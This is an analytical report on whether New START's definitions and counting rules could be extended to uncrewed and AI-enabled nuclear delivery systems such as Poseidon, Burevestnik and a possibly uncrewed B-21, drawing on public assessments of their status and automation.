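# Extending New START to uncrewed and AI-enabled nuclear delivery systems

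## What New START limited and what its expiry means

New START was the last agreement to cap the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia. It entered into force in 2011 and expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. The treaty covered three types of strategic weapon (roughly, weapons of intercontinental range), namely land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) and heavy bombers. Russia has developed other long-range nuclear weapons that the treaty did not count, such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, both of which are uncrewed. The treaty had no rules on artificial intelligence, either in weapons or in decisions about their use.

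Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START on 8 April 2010. It succeeded the 1991 START treaty, which had expired the previous December, and took effect on 5 February 2011. Each side then had seven years to meet the new limits, and both did so on time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). On 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty would have lapsed, the two governments extended it for five years. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, in a dispute linked to the war in Ukraine, and the treaty had not resumed normal operation when it expired.

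### Delivery vehicles, launchers and warheads

A delivery vehicle is the craft that carries a nuclear weapon to its target, such as a missile, bomber or torpedo. A launcher is the device it leaves from, such as a silo, a mobile launch vehicle or a tube in a submarine's hull. Bombers take off from runways and have no launcher in this sense, so New START counted the bombers themselves in its total for launchers.

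"Platform" is a looser term, and not all writers on the subject define it the same way. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) use "launch platform" for the submarine, aircraft or mobile launcher, which has historically had a crew, and "delivery vehicle" for the bomb, missile or torpedo that goes on to the target and does not come back. They would therefore class a bomber as a platform, whereas New START counted it as a delivery vehicle, alongside missiles. The treaty's convention makes forces easier to add up, but theirs separates systems that can return from those that cannot, a distinction that matters a good deal once there is no crew.

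"Warhead" is the most misleading of these terms. It ordinarily means the nuclear explosive, but in New START it meant a unit of account, which the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, prepared by the US government for the Senate, describes as "not a physical item". The physical item on a missile is the reentry vehicle, the part of the front section that survives reentry into the atmosphere and delivers the weapon. One missile can carry several reentry vehicles.

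### The three limits and the counting rules

The central limits were the same for each side:

- 700 deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers;
- 1,550 warheads on those deployed missiles and bombers;
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not.

Within these ceilings each country could choose its own mix of forces. Only bombers equipped for nuclear weapons counted.

A missile is "deployed" when it sits in or on a working launcher. If technicians remove an ICBM from its silo for maintenance, both the missile and the silo become non-deployed. The totals under the 700 and 1,550 limits fall, but the total under the 800 limit does not change because the empty silo still counts. The two presidents had originally agreed to limit only delivery vehicles and warheads. Their negotiators added the 800 ceiling to guard against breakout, a rapid jump above the agreed numbers. Without it, either side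 could have kept many empty silos and idle bombers and loaded them at short notice. The treaty set no central limit on spare missiles. It constrained them indirectly by limiting their launchers, which works only for weapons that need a launcher distinctive enough to count.

New START counted a missile's warheads as the number of reentry vehicles actually on board. The 1991 treaty had attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, and every deployed missile of that type counted at that number even if it carried fewer. This could greatly overstate the total. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out that the last data exchange under the old rules, in July 2009, showed more than 5,900 deployed American warheads, when the Pentagon put the figure below 2,200. Under New START, a reentry vehicle counted as one warhead even if it held a conventional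 weapon. Decoys and ballast on a nuclear-armed missile did not count, and inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that such objects were what their owner declared.

Bombers needed a different counting rule because neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on them from day to day, so a count of the weapons on board would have been zero. The two sides therefore counted each deployed nuclear bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. The United States justified this lenient rule on the grounds that bombers are too slow to make good first-strike weapons and so tend to stabilise a crisis.

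To see how the rules combine, suppose a country has 300 ICBMs in silos with one warhead each, 200 SLBMs with four warheads each, 50 nuclear bombers and 20 empty silos. Its total under the 700 limit is 300 + 200 + 50 = 550. Under the 1,550 limit, where each bomber counts as one warhead, it is 300 + 800 + 50 = 1,150. Under the 800 limit it is 550 + 20 = 570. If each bomber can carry twelve weapons, the bombers could deliver 600 weapons instead of the 50 counted. The country could then deliver 1,700 weapons while remaining in full compliance with the 1,550 limit. The warhead total was therefore an agreed measure that was close to the actual number of warheads on missiles but well below the number of weapons bombers could carry. Extending the limit to a new weapon would require deciding whether to count the warheads it actually carries, as for missiles, or to assign it a fixed number, as for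 bombers.

The two sides used several methods together to check these totals. They shared a database of the numbers, types and locations of their missiles, launchers and bombers, with a unique identifier for every missile and bomber, and updated it every six months. Between updates, they notified each other of most changes within five days; the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* records more than 2,300 notifications by 2012. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, ten at operating bases and eight at places such as storage and repair sites. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile at short notice and counted its reentry vehicles, which the hosts could cover so long as the number remained evident, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. A country that introduced a new type of missile had to hold an exhibition, a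 one-time showing at which the other side took measurements for later reference. Each side also used "national technical means", chiefly satellites, with which the other could not interfere. To help the other side's satellites follow a solid-fuelled missile, a country gave 48 hours' notice before it left the factory.

### Uncrewed, remotely operated, autonomous, AI-enabled

Discussions of newer weapons often conflate four terms. "Uncrewed" means only that nobody is aboard. "Remotely operated" means that a person elsewhere steers the system over a communications link. "Autonomous" means that the system performs some function, such as navigation or target selection, without human input at that moment. "AI-enabled" means that the software performing the function learned its behaviour from data or is similarly complex, unlike simpler automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote by hand.

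These terms describe different properties. An ICBM is uncrewed, and nobody operates it remotely. After launch it navigates autonomously, using inertial instruments or star sightings, as ICBMs have done for decades. But people choose its target and order its launch, and its guidance does not need machine learning. A remotely piloted aircraft is also uncrewed, but a person flies it unless the link fails and it turns for home by itself. A fully crewed bomber would be AI-enabled if it carried machine-learned software that sorts radar contacts or proposes a route.

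The terms "autonomous" and "AI-enabled" are therefore too vague unless someone specifies the function they refer to. Read literally, a ban on "autonomous nuclear weapons" would outlaw every ICBM in service, while a ban on software that selects targets without human approval would still allow those missiles, provided people had set the targets.

The distinction between hand-written rules and machine learning is also worth keeping, though it is less clear in practice. Horowitz and colleagues point out that rule-based systems, sometimes called "first wave" AI, have long been used in nuclear operations, and that they work well in predictable settings and badly in novel ones. Machine-learned systems fail differently. An adversary can feed them deceptive inputs or corrupt their training data, and they can learn behaviour that their designers did not intend. For these reasons, Horowitz and colleagues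 judged in 2019 that machine learning was too immature to run high-risk nuclear tasks without human control. Such systems are far more capable now, so general immaturity is a weaker argument, but the specific ways they fail are still a reason to ask what kind of software is doing a job.

A more basic problem with "uncrewed" as a treaty term is that every missile is uncrewed. New START's definition of a cruise missile already included the word "unmanned". A new category of "uncrewed nuclear delivery vehicles" would include every ICBM and SLBM the treaty counted and exclude little except piloted bombers. It would group Poseidon with the Minuteman, an American ICBM, and so would not distinguish new kinds of systems from old ones.

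People usually have in mind a narrower category, uncrewed platforms, which are vehicles that carry a weapon with nobody aboard and may be able to loiter, be recalled or return. Launching an ICBM is the decision to attack. But if a vehicle can wait for authorisation after leaving its base, Horowitz and his co-authors observe, its launch does not necessarily signal that an attack is imminent. Removing the crew also allows a longer wait. The longest B-2 bomber missions have lasted about 40 hours, whereas uncrewed aircraft have stayed up for 80. A definition based on the ability to loiter, be recalled or return would separate a nuclear-armed drone from an ICBM. It would not clearly cover a one-way torpedo, so a drafter who wants to include both will need more than one test.

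### What ended in February 2026

New START's expiry left American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972. It had less effect on what each side knew about the other, because Russia had stopped sending data and notifications in 2023, the United States had then done the same, and inspections had stopped before the treaty ended. Expiry did not oblige either country to build more weapons. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Russia's foreign minister told parliament his country would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did. That is a policy, and either government can exceed the limits without breaking any treaty.

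Both countries could expand their deployed arsenals quickly, mostly by putting more warheads on missiles they already have. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the United States could raise its ICBM force from 400 warheads to at most 800, and could realistically add 400 to 500 on submarines. Up to 800 weapons are available for its bombers, and crews could load those stored at the bomber bases within days or weeks. Russia could add roughly 400 warheads to its ICBMs and another 200 to 300 at sea, plus hundreds of bomber weapons. If both went to the maximum, each arsenal could nearly double. The Federation considers that highly unlikely, and loading the ICBMs and submarines would take many months or years. Even so, any proposed limit on new weapons should be weighed against this potential growth. A handful of nuclear torpedoes matters politically and perhaps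 militarily, but it is small next to several hundred extra warheads on ordinary missiles, so it would be strange for an agreement to limit the torpedoes and not the missiles.

Expiry also changed what it can mean to "extend" New START, because there is no longer a treaty in force to which new weapons could be added. In 2019, when the treaty was still in force, General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, suggested that the two countries might expand it to bring Russia's new weapons under its limits. Some experts proposed extending its term first and using the extra years to negotiate limits on those weapons under the treaty, since most of them would not enter service until late in the 2020s. The governments extended the treaty for five years but reached no such deal.

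That route is now closed because there is no longer a treaty in force to amend. Article XIV gave New START a life of ten years and allowed an extension of no more than five, and the parties used all five in 2021. Neither side is now obliged to discuss a new kind of weapon in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the US-Russian body that handled questions about carrying out the treaty. No successor is under negotiation. When the Chinese, Russian and American presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint statement set out no steps towards limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

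"Extending New START" to uncrewed or AI-enabled weapons therefore means reusing parts of the expired treaty in a new arrangement, which both governments would have to agree to. Some parts are ideas that anyone can copy, such as counting the reentry vehicles actually on a missile or requiring a country to exhibit a new type of weapon. Others, such as the database, existed only because both governments maintained them. Russia has not updated the database since 2023, so a new arrangement would have to begin with each side declaring what it has, including the weapons that New START already covered.

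## Identifying the weapons at issue

Russia has tested both Poseidon and Burevestnik, but as of late November 2026 there was no solid public evidence that either had entered regular service. The other systems under discussion are further from being fielded as nuclear weapons. The American B-21 bomber may be able to fly without a crew, but US Air Force commanders have said they want people aboard for nuclear missions. Nuclear-armed aerial drones are still only an idea. North Korea says it has tested a nuclear undersea drone, and China has built large undersea drones that have no known nuclear role.

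President Vladimir Putin announced Poseidon and Burevestnik in a March 2018 speech, along with four other weapons. Sarmat is a heavy ICBM, and Avangard is a glide vehicle that an ICBM carries. Kinzhal and Zircon are shorter-range missiles that Russia has fired at Ukraine with conventional warheads.

### Poseidon

Poseidon is about 24 metres long and runs on nuclear power. Ordinary torpedoes use batteries or chemical fuel, which usually limits them to a few tens of kilometres, but a reactor could in principle let Poseidon cross an ocean. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, gives the claimed range as 10,000 kilometres and the maximum depth as 1,000 metres, which might put it beyond the reach of conventional anti-submarine weapons. Its reported top speed is 70 knots, or about 130 kilometres an hour. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian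 nuclear weapons, 2026*, mention rumours of a very large warhead, possibly of several megatons. None of these figures has been independently confirmed.

A submarine ejects the Poseidon torpedo with a booster engine, and the reactor starts afterwards. A single naval analyst reported in 2019 on a launcher that would sit on the seabed, which would remove the need for a submarine. Putin said in 2018 that the targets would be aircraft carrier groups and coastal installations. Nilsen describes Poseidon as a second-strike weapon, meaning that Russia would use it after the first exchange of a nuclear war.

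The test record is short. Underwater trials of the torpedo began in December 2018. Russia apparently aborted a test in November 2022, and in January 2023 the submarine *Belgorod* reportedly ejected a mock-up, which would have tested the launch but not the weapon. There may have been another test in June 2023. On 29 October 2025, eight days after a long Burevestnik flight, Putin announced a new test, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* (2025). He said that for the first time the crew had both launched the torpedo from a submarine and started its reactor, which ran "for a certain period of time".

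According to Putin, Poseidon had been in trials for nearly seven years before its reactor ran after a submarine launch. As quoted, he gave no distance, speed or duration. The test may show that the launch sequence works, but not that the torpedo can travel 10,000 kilometres, hold a course over that distance or reach the right harbour.

Russian statements since then are hard to reconcile. On 4 November 2025, Putin gave awards to the scientists behind both weapons and said the weapons were ready for deployment (Cole, 2026, *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?*). But Kristensen and colleagues did not think Poseidon was operational as of March 2026, and they cite a plan to deliver it to the navy in 2027. In August 2026, the Russian state outlet Vesti was still citing Putin's statement that work on Poseidon would soon be finished.

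The evidence about the submarines is better because they are large and take years to build. *Belgorod* and *Khabarovsk* can each reportedly carry six of the torpedoes. The navy received *Belgorod* in July 2022. *Khabarovsk* is the first of a class that Russia designed for Poseidon. It uses the hull design of the Borei-class missile submarines but is much shorter, because it has no section for ballistic missiles. The Sevmash shipyard began building it in July 2014 and launched it on 1 November 2025, five years after it should have entered service.

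Several Russian military blogs reported that *Khabarovsk* first put to sea on 17 August 2026. When Nilsen wrote the next day, neither the shipyard nor Russian state media had mentioned it. Vesti ran the story on 19 August (Белкин 2026, *Носитель российского "оружия Судного дня" отправился в море*), but attributed the news to *Military Watch Magazine*, so it was repeating a report rather than officially confirming it. Kristensen and colleagues warn about this pattern, in which reports cite one another until a claim looks better established than it is. The voyage seems likely enough. It would mean that the submarine had begun sea trials, and a submarine can be on trials for a long time before it carries any weapons.

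More boats may follow, though probably slowly. Nilsen reports that construction of the second *Khabarovsk*-class submarine, *Orenburg*, began in 2025, and that nobody outside the programme knows whether work on a third has started. Kristensen and colleagues cite a plan for *Orenburg* to join the navy by 2027, which looks unrealistic because *Khabarovsk* took more than eleven years from the start of construction to launch. Kristensen and colleagues expect there will eventually be at least three Poseidon submarines, counting *Belgorod*, and possibly four. At six torpedoes each, the two existing boats could carry 12 and a fleet of four could carry 24.

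*Belgorod* and *Khabarovsk* will be based on the Kamchatka peninsula, in the Pacific, where Russia is building a dedicated Poseidon facility. Nilsen expects the second boat of the new class to join the Northern Fleet in the Arctic. A special port facility at Severodvinsk, on the White Sea, supports the test programme, and both surface ships and *Belgorod* have carried the weapon out to sea from there.

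### Burevestnik

Burevestnik is a ground-launched cruise missile. Defence Industry Europe's *Russia confirms successful test of nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed Burevestnik cruise missile* says that a small solid-fuel booster gets the missile into the air and a nuclear engine then takes over. An ordinary jet engine burns fuel to heat incoming air, which produces thrust as it leaves the back of the engine. In a nuclear jet engine, a reactor supplies the heat, so the missile can keep flying for as long as the reactor and the rest of the machinery keep working.

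Russian outlets have called the engine a "nuclear turbojet". According to The Aviationist (2025), they give the missile a speed of 850 to 1,300 kilometres an hour and an altitude of 25 to 100 metres. Flying that low keeps a missile hidden from ground radar until it is fairly close. Because fuel would not limit its range, it could also take an indirect route and approach from a direction the defender does not watch. It would still be much slower than an ICBM, and a fighter that found it could catch it.

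General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff, told Putin on 26 October 2025 that a Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours on 21 October. The claim is at least internally consistent, since those figures imply an average speed of roughly 930 kilometres an hour, which is within the range reported in the Russian press. The Defence Ministry released no footage of the flight. TWZ's *Skyfall Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile Long-Range Test Claimed By Russia* (2025) called it apparently the first long-endurance test, "if true", and Cole cites a similar judgement by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a think tank in London. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, suggested that the launch may have taken place at Pankovo, a test site on the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya, where a satellite image from August 2025 showed activity.

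Some designs for nuclear jet engines would leave a radioactive trail, so radiation monitoring might show whether the reactor ran. Thord Are Iversen, a Norwegian analyst who works from open sources, knows of no detections by Norwegian or international monitoring networks after flights at Novaya Zemlya. He adds that this does not rule out a trail, because detection also depends on the wind. The lack of detections is therefore weak evidence about whether the reactor ran.

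The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) reports that Russia had tested the missile at least 13 times by 2019, and that US intelligence and Western analysts considered only two of those tests even partly successful. One missile fell into the sea, and Kristensen and colleagues link the attempt to recover it to the 2019 explosion near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, that killed five scientists and two soldiers. In October 2023 Putin announced a successful test but gave no details.

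If the October 2025 flight happened as Gerasimov described it, it was a real advance. But one success does not rule out that the missile fails most of the time, especially given its record. At the October meeting, Putin said that the decisive tests were complete but, as New Atlas quotes him, that much work remained before the weapon could go on combat alert. Nine days later he called it ready for deployment.

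In August 2026 Russia appeared to be preparing for more flights. Both of its Il-976 aircraft, which track missiles and record test data, had arrived at the Rogachevo airfield on Novaya Zemlya along with an A-50 radar plane. Support ships then sailed to positions on both sides of the archipelago's northern island, in what Iversen took to be a rehearsal. New tests would suggest that the programme still had work to finish ten months after Putin declared the testing complete. They would not prove that the missile is defective, since armed forces keep testing missiles long after accepting them.

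In 2024 Decker Eveleth, an analyst at the CNA Corporation, an American research organisation, used satellite images to identify a probable launch base for the Burevestnik next to Vologda-20, a national nuclear storage site some 360 kilometres north of Moscow. The base has nine launch pads in three groups, with earth banks around them to contain an explosion and roads connecting them to the nuclear bunkers. *Busting the Burevestnik* (Lewis and Eveleth 2024) discusses how Eveleth found the base and why Russia might put such a dangerous missile so close to large cities.

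Kristensen and colleagues call this arrangement highly unusual because Russia does not normally put missile launchers beside warhead storage. Construction began in 2021, and by March 2026 the builders had finished only four of nine suspected launcher garages. They think the base is probably working on integrating the Burevestnik missile, which would still be some way from entering duty. The link between the site and Burevestnik is also inferred from the layout.

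### How far to trust the announcements

Sarmat is a useful comparison because it was part of the same 2018 announcement and outsiders can observe its silos. Russia had planned to introduce it in 2018. In November 2022 the head of the missile's design bureau said that serial production had begun, and a year later the state news agency TASS reported that the first regiment was on "experimental combat duty". Yet as of March 2026 Kristensen and colleagues judged that no Sarmat was in a silo and on duty. In May 2026 the missile had its second known successful flight test. Cole reports that satellite images from November suggest it may be entering service.

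Russian officials have announced a weapon about three years too early, but the weapon does seem to be arriving. That is a reason not to take the November 2025 statement about Poseidon and Burevestnik at face value, but also not to assume that those two weapons will never enter service.

Even if tests succeed, Russia may not be able to manufacture these weapons in quantity to the same standard. *Signal and Substance*, an assessment of Russian nuclear modernisation by the consultancy Grey Dynamics, lists limited industrial capacity among the problems of Sarmat, Poseidon and Burevestnik. Russian defence sources said in 2023 that a "first batch" of Poseidon torpedoes was ready for *Belgorod*. But Poseidon's reactor did not run after a submarine launch until more than two years later, so that batch may have consisted of test articles, or of weapons whose design was not final.

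Russia could deploy at most about 21 of these weapons in the next few years, with 12 torpedoes on two submarines and nine cruise missiles on nine pads. This assumes that each pad holds one missile and that Russia has no reloads. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, so the new weapons would add just over 1 per cent.

### Bombers without crews and nuclear-armed drones

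The B-21 Raider, the new American heavy bomber, will be able to carry nuclear weapons. Reports during its development described it as "optionally manned", meaning the design allows for flight without a crew. Horowitz and colleagues collected Air Force statements on uncrewed nuclear bombers. A 2013 Air Force plan for remotely piloted aircraft stated that nuclear strike "may not be technically feasible unless safeguards are developed", and that even then the service might not consider it. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then commanded the Air Force's bombers and ICBMs, said he was planning on a crew for the B-21. He said he liked having "the man in the loop", particularly because the aircraft would have both nuclear and conventional missions.

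The B-21 first flew in November 2023 with a crew aboard, so an inventory should list it as a crewed bomber with a possible uncrewed version. The statements about nuclear missions are good evidence of what the Air Force wanted at the time, but they are old, and a later government isn't bound by a planning document or a general's preference.

Russia has been vaguer and more ambitious. In 2012 a lieutenant general in its air force said that the country could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. Such an aircraft is a distant prospect at best, judging by the pace of work on Russia's next crewed bomber, the PAK DA. The government signed a contract for the PAK DA in 2013, and as of March 2026 the factory was still assembling the first prototype for ground tests.

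Shorter-range drones would be easier to build, and many countries already have aircraft that could lift a small nuclear warhead. But no state is publicly known to have put a nuclear-armed aerial drone into service. Horowitz and colleagues mention one report that North Korea might use drones to scatter radioactive material over South Korea. Those drones would carry radiological weapons, which contaminate an area without a nuclear explosion, so they would not count as nuclear-armed.

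### Undersea drones in North Korea and China

North Korea is the only country besides Russia to have announced an undersea drone with a nuclear role. Its state media reported the first test of the drone, called Haeil, in March 2023 and said it was meant to destroy ships and ports with a radioactive wave. A second version supposedly covered 1,000 kilometres in about 71 hours the following month, averaging some 14 kilometres an hour, roughly a tenth of Poseidon's claimed speed. A drone with that performance might threaten ports in South Korea or Japan but could not cross the Pacific. South Korea's military said at the time that the North had probably exaggerated, and there is no public proof that a working nuclear warhead exists for it.

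China showed very large undersea drones at a military parade in Beijing in September 2025. Outside analysts have mostly discussed reconnaissance and minelaying as their likely roles. China has not announced a nuclear role for them, and their size alone is not evidence of one. The same caution applies to Surrogat, an undersea drone that Russia's next class of missile submarines might carry. Kristensen and colleagues mention it as part of a submarine concept that may not appear until the late 2030s, and they do not describe it as a nuclear weapon.

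### Which functions are automated

An uncrewed weapon may need software to hold a course, avoid defences, choose a target or decide when to attack. These functions vary widely in importance and in how much people outside the programmes know about them. For a one-way weapon, "release" in the table below means launch, unless the weapon can wait for orders afterwards.

| System | Route-following and navigation | Evasion | Target selection | Weapon release |
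|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poseidon | Automated | Disputed press report of AI | No evidence of automation | People order the launch; ability to take later orders unknown |
| Burevestnik | Automated | Russia claims evasive manoeuvres; method unknown | No evidence of automation | People order the launch; ability to take later orders unknown |
| B-21 | Crew aboard; uncrewed flight a design option | Not public | No evidence of automation | Crew, according to Air Force plans |
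| Haeil | Probably automated | None known | No evidence of automation | Not public |
| Chinese undersea drones | Probably automated | Not public | Not public | No known nuclear weapon |
| Nuclear-armed aerial drones | None known to exist | None known to exist | None known to exist | None known to exist |

The navigation entries for the two Russian weapons are based more on physics than on Russian statements. Radio waves travel poorly through seawater, so nobody could steer Poseidon continuously across an ocean. A cruise missile that flies for 15 hours at treetop height also has to correct its own course. Neither task requires machine learning. For decades, cruise missiles have followed stored routes using inertial instruments and terrain matching.

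The only specific suggestion of AI concerns Poseidon. A 2016 Russian press article said the torpedo might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces on the way to its target. H. I. Sutton, the naval analyst who reported on the seabed launcher, disagreed and expected its routes and operating modes to be simple, and therefore reliable. Sutton's view seems more plausible. If the claimed speed and depth are anywhere near right, the torpedo would be hard to stop even with simple tactics. Training software to evade real defences would also take a lot of data on how those defences behave. Russia could generate some in simulation, but it would have few chances to check the result with a nuclear-powered torpedo it has rarely tested.

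Gerasimov said that Burevestnik manoeuvred vertically and horizontally during its October flight and showed that it could evade missile and air defences. A missile can make such manoeuvres by following a route programmed before launch. Reacting to a threat in flight would require sensors to detect it and software to respond, and no public evidence shows that Burevestnik has either.

Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence in 2019 that Poseidon could select its own targets, and later accounts of its tests provide none. The public evidence supports only conventional automation in both Poseidon and Burevestnik. It cannot rule out AI, because a software change would not be visible from outside the weapon. Still, an agreement that described either as an "AI weapon" would be making an unproven claim.

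### The case for and against uncrewed nuclear platforms

Horowitz and colleagues expected a state's decision on whether to deploy uncrewed nuclear weapons to depend mainly on how secure it feels. A government has little reason to accept the risks of these weapons if it trusts its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack (its second strike), but it might accept them if it fears losing that ability.

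Uncrewed bombers would attract the fearful state mostly because of their endurance. Aircraft are easy targets on the ground and much harder to destroy in a surprise attack once they are in the air. With no pilots to tire, an uncrewed bomber could wait near its targets to strike sooner, or stay visibly on station during a crisis as a warning. A poorer nuclear state might also see drones as a cheap substitute for long-range bombers, although a cheap drone would be easier to shoot down. A ruler who fears a coup might prefer a force that a few trusted people can control over one that relies on many officers.

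The main objection concerns custody. When an uncrewed aircraft patrols with a nuclear weapon, no one is aboard to guard the weapon, disable it or notice that something has gone wrong. Control then depends on a radio link and software. If the link fails, the software can fly the aircraft home, but this does not always work. In 2011 an American RQ-170 stealth drone came down in Iran, and Iran obtained its technology. The same accident with a nuclear weapon aboard would be far worse, and during a crisis it could look like an attack.

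Keeping the link open allows commanders to recall the aircraft, but it also gives intruders a possible way in. Horowitz and colleagues consider an extreme and, in their view, unlikely case in which a third party hijacks one state's system and attacks another state with it, starting a war between the two. Cutting the link would make such an intrusion harder, but it would also make recall impossible, and malicious software could still get in through maintenance equipment on the ground. Better encryption helps with part of this problem, but no design provides dependable recall without also giving attackers a target.

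Recall matters even for a one-way weapon if the weapon is slow. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that Poseidon, travelling at 70 knots, would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, and about 57 hours from the Barents Sea. Seattle is a little over 5,000 kilometres from Kamchatka, so the journey from the planned Pacific base would also take around 40 hours. Two governments could agree to stop a war while a multi-megaton torpedo was still a day from a city. The ceasefire might collapse if Russia could not recall the torpedo, and a recall order would have to reach a fast-moving object deep underwater, where radio hardly works.

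Horowitz and colleagues also doubted that Poseidon would add much to Russia's deterrent. The torpedo could hit ports and coastal cities but not inland missile silos or command centres. Even if it always reached its target, it would therefore only partly address Russia's fear that American missile defences, combined with precise conventional strikes, could one day weaken its retaliation.

The record since 2019 partly fits their main prediction. Russia and North Korea, the two countries that have announced nuclear undersea drones, both worry about American strikes and missile defences. The United States, which is more confident in its second strike, has not announced one. But the sample is very small, and the motive is hard to isolate. Russia has about 1,600 warheads deployed on land-based and submarine missiles, so its ability to retaliate hardly depends on a dozen torpedoes. Lewis and Eveleth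 discuss bureaucratic politics as a possible reason for Burevestnik, and that would explain the missile without second-strike fears.

The prediction is less accurate about the kind of system an insecure state would build. Most of the argument is about uncrewed platforms that go on patrol with a nuclear weapon and come back, and no state is known to have deployed one. The crews of *Belgorod* and *Khabarovsk* would keep custody of Poseidon until launch. Poseidon would then travel uncrewed, as every missile does, but its journey would be much longer.

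In June 2025 Russia also saw why a state might want its bombers in the air, when Ukrainian drones attacked five Russian air bases and destroyed seven Tu-95 bombers on the ground. Satellite images since then show that Russia responded by concentrating most of its Tu-95s at Ukrainka, a base in the far east, and scattering its Tu-160s. Both measures are much cheaper than an uncrewed nuclear patrol, and they keep the weapons under human control.

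The objections about lost links and hijacking are therefore largely untested for nuclear weapons. In the related Nyonoksa accident, an uncrewed nuclear-powered vehicle ended up on the seabed after a failed flight test, and people died, apparently while trying to recover it. But no warhead or lost radio link is known to have played a part.

Burevestnik is the system most likely to change this assessment. If it can fly for 15 hours or longer, Russia could in theory launch it early in a crisis, keep it circling over the Arctic and decide later whether to attack. It would then be like a patrolling platform that cannot land, and it would have the custody problems of a drone while also carrying a running reactor. Delaying the decision this way would require a reliable communications link and a missile that can act on new orders in flight. Russia has not said publicly whether Burevestnik has either,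 and a 14,000-kilometre flight along a stored route would not demonstrate them.

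## Testing each weapon against the treaty's definitions

Part One of New START's Protocol defined 90 terms, which determined which weapons were accountable, meaning counted under the limits and subject to verification. The treaty did not define "strategic offensive arm". Its limits did not cover a weapon that fell outside the definitions of ICBM, SLBM and heavy bomber, whatever the weapon's range or explosive power. The limits covered Sarmat and Avangard but not Poseidon or Burevestnik. They probably would not have covered an uncrewed bomber either, because of one word in the definition of "aircraft".

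### The word "manned"

To find out whether a bomber counted, a drafter has to follow four definitions, each of which relies on the one before:

1. An aircraft is "any manned machine" that the air can hold up by some means other than a cushion against the ground.
2. An airplane is a powered, heavier-than-air aircraft that gets its lift mainly from fixed surfaces such as wings.
3. A bomber is an airplane of a type, any one of which its owner built or converted to carry bombs or air-to-surface missiles.
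4. A heavy bomber is a bomber of a type, any one of which either has a range above 8,000 kilometres or carries long-range nuclear cruise missiles, "long-range" here meaning more than 600 kilometres.

A bomber with no place for a crew does not meet the treaty's definition of an aircraft, which covers only manned machines. It therefore does not count as an airplane, a bomber or a heavy bomber under the treaty, even if it is as big as a B-52 and carries the same weapons.

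The gap would have affected other parts of the treaty. An "air base" was a place that housed deployed heavy bombers, so an airfield with only uncrewed bombers would not have been one, and inspectors would have had no right to visit it as one. A missile became an "air-launched cruise missile" only after its owner had tested one of that type from an aircraft or deployed one on a bomber. A missile that had flown only from uncrewed bombers would not have qualified. These consequences are inferences from the wording, since neither country had such a bomber and the question never came up.

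What the negotiators meant by "manned" is harder to establish. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* repeats the word without explaining it. The 1991 START treaty had the same definition, and the American commentary on that treaty, the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, lists the machines the definition covers, including airships, helicopters, gliders and some craft that skim the sea but can also climb. The list leaves out hovercraft and does not mention crews.

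Both commentaries note that the definition of a cruise missile separates such missiles from "remotely piloted airplanes". American officials therefore knew about these aircraft in 1991 and 2010, and did not think they were cruise missiles. But the phrase contradicts the treaty's terms, under which every airplane is manned. Perhaps the officials were using "airplane" in its everyday sense. Or perhaps they thought a pilot on the ground was enough to make an aircraft "manned", in which case a remotely piloted bomber would count as manned and one that flew itself would not. The first explanation seems more likely, because such an unusual meaning of "manned" would normally be explained.

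An agreed statement attached to START also suggests that the negotiators did not apply the word "manned" very strictly in defining aircraft. The statement banned nuclear weapons on lighter-than-air aircraft, and its examples included drifting aerostats, balloons that normally carry nobody.

The negotiators most plausibly included "manned" to exclude cruise missiles, though this is an inference. A cruise missile has an engine and wings, so it would otherwise meet the definition of an airplane. They described aircraft as manned and cruise missiles as unmanned, which covered nearly everything that flew with wings in 1991, but an uncrewed bomber fits neither description.

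An uncrewed successor to the B-52 could also be counted on the basis of the treaty's purpose because, according to the New START commentary, the definitions were meant to capture modernised replacements for the weapons that the treaty limited. A government could make this argument in good faith to count the other side's uncrewed bombers. But the plain text would support a government that wanted to leave out its own, and no court or arbitrator would have settled the dispute.

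### Bombers that can fly with or without a crew

Suppose some of the US Air Force's B-21s can fly with or without a crew. "Manned" could mean that someone is aboard at the time, or that the aircraft is designed to carry a crew. The first reading leads to absurd results, because a B-52 would stop counting as an aircraft whenever its crew got out, and inspectors at air bases mostly looked at parked bombers. On the second reading, a B-21 with a working cockpit counts even when it flies without a crew.

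If the Air Force also bought some B-21s without cockpits, the phrase "of a type, any one of which" might mean that a single crewed B-21 would make them heavy bombers too. The commentary explains that under START, one bomber that met either test for a heavy bomber made every bomber of its type a heavy bomber. This stopped a country from exempting individual aircraft by claiming that they lacked the range or the missiles.

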